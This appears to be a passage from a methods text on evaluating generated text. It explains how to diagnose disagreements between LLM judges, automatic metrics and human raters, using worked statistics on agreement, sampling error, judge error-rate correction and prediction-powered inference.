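A judge's correlation with human ratings is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the human raters agreed with one another. Morabito and colleagues had members of their laboratory rate 54 results from each of the three tasks, with three raters per task, and compared these ratings with GPT-5's. The first two columns give their Spearman correlations. The last column uses the formula given earlier for panels of judges to estimate how well a fourth person would match the average of the three, if that person agreed with each of them as closely as they agreed with one another.

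| Task | Two people | Judge and the average of three people | Fourth person and the average (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating a picture | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Writing to an employer | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Inventing funny acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.41 |

Morabito and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that the judge agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other. But the judge was compared with the average of three people's ratings, which is easier to match than one person's. By the fairer estimate, the judge was slightly better than a person at comparing pictures and less than half as good on the two writing tasks. With only 54 items, the true correlations behind the measured values of 0.171 and 0.156 could easily be zero.

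People also agreed less about the acronyms than about the pictures, so the judge does not account for the whole difference between 0.575 and 0.156. The pictures had a fixed target, whereas two people can reasonably disagree about whether "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" is funny. Adding raters would make the average rating steadier, but it would not remove these differences in taste.

### Whether people or the data set the standard

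One view is that human judgement defines quality. People write and generate texts for other people to read, and looking up facts can't settle whether a sentence is fluent or funny. If most readers find a text clumsy, a metric that gives it a high fluency score is wrong. Wei and Jia's definition of true quality is based on this view.

A claim that rests on human judgement has to specify who the raters were and what instructions they had. Hosking and colleagues found that when raters had just checked a response for particular errors, their overall scores depended more on those errors than the scores of raters who had not done the check.

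The opposing view is that when a property can be checked against the data, the data determine the correct answer, whatever the raters say. If the data include Chopin's birth year, "Chopin was born in Poland" omits it even if a thousand raters give the sentence full marks. Human ratings of such properties are measurements that can be wrong, and the experiments with assertive text show how badly raters can perform when nobody makes them check.

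Checking still involves some interpretation. Thomson and Reiter's annotators disagreed about a sentence on a team's "frontcourt" because some people use the word for two players and others for three. All three annotators agreed that another sentence was wrong, but two counted seven errors and the third counted nine because they disagreed about which player it described. Such cases seem uncommon in sports statistics. For 88% of the 796 rechecked errors, all four checkers thought nobody would dispute the error. But a majority of annotators had already accepted each of these errors, so the hardest cases may be missing.

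The second view is the better one for semantic accuracy, and the first is better for qualities that exist only in a reader's response. In practice, this means collecting different evidence for each criterion:

| Criterion | Better standard | What to ask people for |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | The input | A yes or no for each triple |
| Additions and contradictions | The input, or the real world if the text should be true of it | The exact words that are wrong, with a second check |
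| Grammaticality | Competent speakers of the language | Marked errors |
| Fluency and clarity | The intended readers | Scores from many readers |
| Humour and persuasiveness | The intended readers | Scores from many readers, with the spread as well as the average |

Detecting some errors requires both standards. In an example that Thomson and Reiter assembled from generated reports, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" comes right after a sentence about a Memphis Grizzlies player. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. The statistics show which team he played for, but only a reader can tell that the sentence suggests he played for the Grizzlies.

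## How to interpret a disagreement between a metric, a judge and people

Suppose an LLM judge reports additions in 10% of system A's outputs and 8% of system B's, but people give A the higher score for No-Additions. The judge may be wrong, the people may have overlooked additions, or the difference may be chance. Running more metrics and going with the majority isn't a good way to decide, because several metrics that agree may provide little more evidence than one. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) found that the rankings of systems by the automatic metrics of the time were much more similar to one another than to human rankings.

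Each possible cause should produce a different pattern in the scores, so an evaluator can often narrow down the causes before paying for new annotations. The table lists the causes in a sensible order to check them. More than one may be present.

| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| The raters scored different qualities or saw different material | They disagree mostly about outputs that are good in one respect and bad in another, and agree more once they have the same instructions and material |
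| One rater is more lenient | The gap in scores is similar for every system, and the ranking stays the same |
| Random error | The gap goes in both directions, and its average settles down as the number of outputs grows |
| A rater shares a model or training data with a system | One judge, or one group of related metrics, gives extra points to that system and its relatives |
| A surface feature influences the scores | The gap grows with the feature, even among the outputs of one system |
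| People missed errors | Annotators who have to mark errors find them in outputs that earlier raters scored highly |

### The same quality and the same material

Faulty data can look like a disagreement, and it takes little effort to find. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes a procedure for checking judges before experts rate anything. It begins with a search for missing scores, scores outside the scale, duplicated columns, judges that give every text the same score, and truncated outputs. In the paper's test, on models that coach dental-hygiene students, truncated outputs partly explained one model's lower scores.

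The next step is to compare the instructions given to the judge and to the human raters. If the judge's prompt asked for "accuracy" and people scored No-Additions, the two can disagree about an altered birth year for Lady Gaga and both be right. Having the judge rescore some outputs with the human raters' exact instructions directly tests whether the instructions caused the disagreement. Even then, the judge and the human raters may not follow the instructions equally well. GEM's raters, for example, apparently let fluency affect their accuracy scores.

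Human raters and the judge also need to see the same material. A person who can look at a reference has information that a reference-free judge lacks, so the two may disagree even if both evaluate the text carefully.

### Scores, single outputs or rankings

When the judge and the human raters use the same scale, the evaluator can subtract the human average from the judge's average to get a gap for each system. Suppose people score A at 5.8 and B at 5.5. If the judge's gap is 1.0 for both, its scores are 6.8 and 6.5, and the order stays the same. If the gap is 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B, the scores are 6.8 and 6.9, and the order flips. A judge that is equally lenient toward both systems can't reverse their order, because the gaps have to differ by more than the human scores do. In GEM, the judges' gap for omissions was between 0.96 and 1.46 for all six systems, so most of it was leniency toward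 all the systems.

Most metrics have their own scale, so their scores can't be subtracted from human ones. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, convert them first:

1. Pool the outputs of all systems and fit a rising curve that gives the average human score for each metric score.
2. Use the curve to predict each system's human score from its metric scores.
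3. Subtract the system's actual human score. A positive result means that the metric overrates the system.

They applied this to xCOMET and 15 Chinese-to-English translation systems. The human scores are penalties for errors, so the best possible score is 0. These are four of the systems, with ranks in brackets:

| System | Human score | xCOMET | Predicted minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 (1) | 0.889 (2) | −0.82 |
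| GPT-4 | −2.31 (2) | 0.893 (1) | −0.49 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.43 (12) | 0.820 (15) | 0.53 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 (15) | 0.831 (12) | 2.00 |

An xCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT but −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy. Von Däniken and colleagues conclude that the metric doesn't score all systems the same way.

Part of this pattern would appear even with an unbiased metric. If the metric makes random errors, a low score for a generally good system is more likely to be a mistake than a low score for a bad one. The pooled curve doesn't account for this, so it underrates good systems and overrates bad ones without changing their order. But xCOMET ranked NLLB-Greedy above ONLINE-M, although people rated ONLINE-M more than a point better. Such random errors can't explain a reversal that large in scores averaged over more than a thousand segments, so some bias is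 likely.

### Sampling error

In the opening example, the judge's error rates for A and B differ by two percentage points. With 200 outputs per system, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3.6 to 7.6 points, so the judge and the people may not disagree about the ranking. With 2,000 outputs per system, it runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points.

Correlations over a few systems are even less certain. To get an approximate 95% interval for a Pearson correlation r over n systems, convert it to

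z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), and convert both limits back.

| Number of systems | Interval for r = 0.6 | Interval for r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.85 to 0.99 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 6 | −0.41 to 0.95 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

With six systems, a judge that correlates with people at 0.9 and a metric that correlates at 0.6 could easily be equally good. Confidence intervals for these correlations show how well a judge or metric might do on other systems of the same kind. Someone who only has to choose among these six should instead resample the inputs, recalculate each system's average score each time and count how often two systems change places.

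### Unreliable ratings

More outputs narrow the interval around a correlation, but they don't remove the effect of random error in the single scores. That error pulls the correlation towards zero:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a rater's scores that isn't random error. Suppose a judge's scores for single outputs correlate with human scores at 0.45, and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the human scores and 0.9 for the judge's. Without random error, the correlation would be about 0.45 / √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from random error, mostly in the human scores.

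This correction is easy to misuse. It requires the reliability of the same scores that were used in the correlation. If 0.5 is the reliability of one person's scores but the evaluator used the average of three people, the reliability is 0.75 and the corrected correlation is only 0.55. The result is also sensitive to the reliability estimate, since a human reliability of 0.3 instead of 0.5 would give 0.87.

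The formula also assumes that the two raters' random errors are unrelated. If people and the judge both overrate the accuracy of fluent texts, this shared error raises the correlation between their scores, and the correction raises it further.

### Whether another person would disagree as much

A judge may disagree with people no more than people disagree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, devised a test for this. It needs at least three people who have rated the same outputs, usually 50 to 100 of them:

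1. Set one person aside. For each output, measure how far the judge's score is from the other people's scores, and do the same for the absent person's score.
2. Calculate the share of outputs on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
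4. Repeat this for each person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge gives an output 7 for omissions, the absent person gives it 4, and the other two people give it 7 and 6. The judge's typical distance from the other two is √((0² + 1²) / 2) = 0.71, and the absent person's is √((3² + 2²) / 2) = 2.55. The judge is closer, so it wins on this output, even if the absent person was the only one who noticed a missing fact.

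Suppose the judge is at least as close on 62 of 100 outputs and the person on 55, with ε at 0.1. The test compares 62% with 45%, which is 55% minus ε, and gives a p-value of about 0.03. Even if the test gave the same p-value for all three people, the judge would fail, because the correction for three tests requires 0.027 or less. Calderon and colleagues found that an ε of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150 outputs.

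The test uses the remaining raters' shared opinion as the standard, so weak raters make it easier to pass. When errors are rare, a judge that never reports one could also pass. In SummEval, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the article. Mistral 7B, an old model, passed the test for consistency because it also gave high scores to nearly every summary, while the stronger models failed. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend a separate test for each quality and offer a version that gives rare scores more weight.

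The original test also needs the same people to rate many of the same outputs, which is unusual in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per output, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's α before and after. By default, the judge may increase disagreement (1 − α) by at most 10%. If people's α is 0.64, as for omissions in GEM, disagreement may rise from 0.36 to about 0.40, so α with the judge included must stay above about 0.60 with statistical confidence.

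Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or in 95 when the researchers picked each judge's best prompting method. One image dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that matched or exceeded human accuracy passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when α among the human raters is below 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when α was below 0.1. Neither test can detect a bias that the raters and the judge share. If the raters and the judge both overlook plausible additions, they agree, and the judge looks like a good replacement.

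### Shared models and surface features

A judge with self-preference should favor its own family's system more than a control judge does. The screening procedure tests for this by comparing the two judges' scores. Suppose the suspect judge gives its own family's system 4.6 and another system 4.2, while the control gives them 4.3 and 4.2. The suspect's difference is 0.4 and the control's is 0.1, so the excess is 0.3. The procedure reports a bias only if the excess has the expected sign and its confidence interval excludes zero.

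None of the five judges in the dental-hygiene test met this criterion, though the test could have missed a small bias. The control should come from a model family unrelated to either system, or its own biases will distort the comparison.

The same comparison can detect metric interference, with a dissimilar metric or human scores as the control.

To check whether a judge favours a surface feature such as length, the evaluator can look at each system's outputs separately. If the judge favours long texts, the gap between its scores and people's should grow with length within each system's outputs. If the gap grows only when the outputs are pooled, the cause may be some other property of the system with the longer texts. Longer texts also tend to state more facts, which gives people more to check, so the best confirmation is a controlled test that changes only the length.

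### Marking errors in the disputed outputs

These checks can make one explanation more likely, but only reading the texts can establish which evaluation was right. Annotators should mark errors, including missing triples, without seeing the earlier scores.

They should also annotate a random sample of the undisputed outputs, because the judge and the people can both miss the same addition, such as "composer" in the Chopin sentence. The two samples need different weights. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are disputed, and the annotators check all 50 and 100 of the other 950. They find additions in 30 of the disputed outputs and in 4 of the others. Each undisputed output they checked represents 9.5 outputs, so the estimated total is 30 + 4 × 9.5 = 68, or 6.8%. Dividing 34 by 150 would give 23%, which is too high because disputed outputs are overrepresented among those checked.

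Finding the outputs on which a language-model judge and human raters disagree normally requires human ratings. Ehara (2026), in *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, tried to predict these disagreements without human ratings. Two language models rated the difficulty of 10,004 English sentences on a six-level scale, and a much smaller model turned each sentence into a vector. Ehara calculated the direction between the average vectors of the two most common levels, and flagged ratings that didn't fit the sentence's position along that direction.

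The predictions were weak. Given one disputed and one undisputed rating picked at random, the best version ranked the disputed one as more suspicious only 54–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge's own probability for its rating did slightly better than the best version when the target was one of the two human experts, and worse when it was the other.

The 20 most suspicious cases were more useful. Between 17 and 20 of them differed from the expert's rating, compared with apparently roughly half to two thirds of all ratings. The method could supply some disputed outputs to annotate, but it can't show that the rest were rated correctly. It would probably do worse on semantic accuracy, because changing 1810 to 1801 in a sentence barely changes the sentence's vector.

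### A case from reverse engineering

*Beyond Text Matching* (Shang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared how closely LLM judges and reference-based metrics agree with experts in a task far from data-to-text. Security analysts often have only the compiled version of a program. Software can turn it back into readable code, but without the original function names and comments. Language models then propose a name for a function, summarise it or tidy its code. Three experts rated 1,233 of these outputs from 1 to 5, and nine LLM judges rated them without a reference. The judges' correlations with the experts averaged 0.63, against 0.35 for the metrics, although the researchers chose each judge's settings using the same data.

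They counted the experts as disagreeing about an output if the three experts' scores differed by at least two points. They counted the judges as disagreeing with people if the judges' average was at least two points from the final human score. The last column shows the overlap we would expect if the two kinds of disagreement were unrelated.

| Task | Outputs | Divided people | Divided people from judges | Both | Expected by chance |
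|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names | 411 | 73 | 70 | 12 | 12.4 |
| Summaries | 411 | 105 | 18 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Tidied code | 411 | 75 | 61 | 5 | 11.1 |
| Total | 1,233 | 253 | 149 | 23 | 28.2 |

Shang and colleagues conclude that disagreement among people is largely distinct from disagreement between people and the judges. Dropping every output on which people disagreed with each other would still have left 126 of the 149 disputes with the judges.

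But the definitions also kept the overlap small. The experts disagreed mainly about outputs of medium quality. If the final human score is 3, the judges' average can be two points away only if all nine judges give a 1 or all nine give a 5. Outputs the experts disagreed about therefore had little chance of entering the second group.

The researchers inspected 100 of the 149 disputes. In 34, the code lacked clues such as readable text or calls to known functions, and in 14 the judge would have needed other parts of the program. In 12, the judges had rewarded a fluent output that the code didn't support. Only the experts could consult the original source code, so the first two groups may reflect that difference and not a bias. The researchers could test this by giving the judges the source code as well.

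Three of the judges had also written some of the outputs. Their correlations with the experts were about the same on their own outputs as on others', and Shang and colleagues take this as evidence against self-preference. But a constant bonus for a judge's own outputs wouldn't affect these correlations. Comparing the judge's scores with those of a control judge could reveal such a bonus.

### Correcting a judge's error rate

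Once annotators have marked the errors, the evaluator can calculate two figures for the judge. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it passes. The rate at which it flags outputs is then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

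Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. It can settle the opening example:

| System | Observed rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.7 | 0.95 | 7.7% |
| B | 8% | 0.7 | 0.95 | 4.6% |
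| B, if the judge misses more of its errors | 8% | 0.4 | 0.95 | 8.6% |

If the judge detects both systems' errors equally well, B makes fewer additions, but if it detects only 40% of B's, B makes more, and the people who preferred A were right. Such a difference in detection is realistic because Priyanka and colleagues' judges detected corrupted names far better than plausible additions. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) had already reported that metrics' error rates tend to differ between systems, so each system needs its own estimate.

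*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when a judge's error rates aren't estimated separately for each model. Two judges, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large, graded exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each judge and model, Fiedler calculated J, the denominator of the correction (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In mathematics, Gemma 4 had nearly the same J for both models, 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models in biology could therefore give a confident result in the wrong direction.

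A small J magnifies every mistake in the inputs, so Fiedler recommends reporting it for each system. Similar values of J don't justify sharing error rates, though. A judge with sensitivity 0.75 and specificity 0.90 has the same J (0.65) as one with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.95, but an observed rate of 10% implies a true rate of 0% for the first and 7.7% for the second.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that specificity matters most when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs contain an addition, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 will flag 5.9% of outputs, and most of those flags will be false. Perfect sensitivity would barely change that figure, while a specificity of 0.99 would lower it to 1.9%. If the observed rate is below the judge's estimated false-positive rate, the correction gives a negative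 result, which means that the judge's estimated error rates are wrong or the sample is too small.

A judge that flags nothing provides little reassurance if it misses many errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that found about a fifth of the problems in conversations with automated agents. If such a judge flags no errors in 100 outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as 15%.

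The corrected rate also needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments made a similar point, with a sensitivity of 0.871 on 70 similar pairs and a specificity of 0.968 on 94 others. The researchers resampled the reviewed papers 10,000 times, and each time they drew new values for sensitivity and specificity and applied the correction. The interval was the middle 95% of the results. They acknowledge that they assumed, without testing it, that the same error rates hold for pairs of human-written comments, since the labelled pairs included none.

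When errors are rare, these estimates require checking many outputs. If the sensitivity of 0.7 for system A came from 20 faulty outputs, its 95% interval would be about 0.48 to 0.86. At a true error rate of 7.7%, finding 20 faulty outputs would require checking about 260 randomly chosen ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

The error-rate correction works for yes/no decisions. For average scores, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that makes no assumption about how good the judge is. The judge scores all the outputs, people score a random sample, and the estimate is

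judge's average over all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) over the sample

Suppose the judge's average score over 2,000 outputs is 6.5. People also rated 100 of these outputs, and on those the human average is 5.4 and the judge's is 6.6, so the judge scored them 1.2 points higher than people did. Subtracting 1.2 from 6.5 gives an estimated human average of 5.3 for all 2,000.

The benefit is a smaller standard error. If the two samples are independent, it is

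√(σ_judge² / N + σ_difference² / n)

where N is the number of outputs with only a judge's score, n is the number with human scores, and σ_difference is the standard deviation of the difference between the two. Let the standard deviation be 1.5 for human scores and 1.2 for the judge's, with N at 2,000 and n at 100. The 100 human ratings alone have a standard error of 0.15.

| Correlation between judge and people | Standard deviation of the difference | Standard error of the estimate |
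|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.094 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.152 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the judge makes 100 human ratings as precise as about 255. At 0.4, it makes the estimate slightly worse than the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by giving the judge a weight, λ:

human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average over all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. When the correlation is 0.4, using the best λ (about 0.48 here) lowers the standard error to 0.138.

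The main assumption is that the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same population as the rest. Labelling only the disputed outputs would violate this assumption, unless the evaluator weights them as described above. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds that the judge must be independent of the labelled data, so the evaluator should not tune the judge's prompt on the same outputs.

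To compare A and B, people have to label a sample from each system, because the gap between the judge and the human labels may differ between the two. The method corrects the judge only towards those labels, so for semantic accuracy they should come from errors that people have marked.
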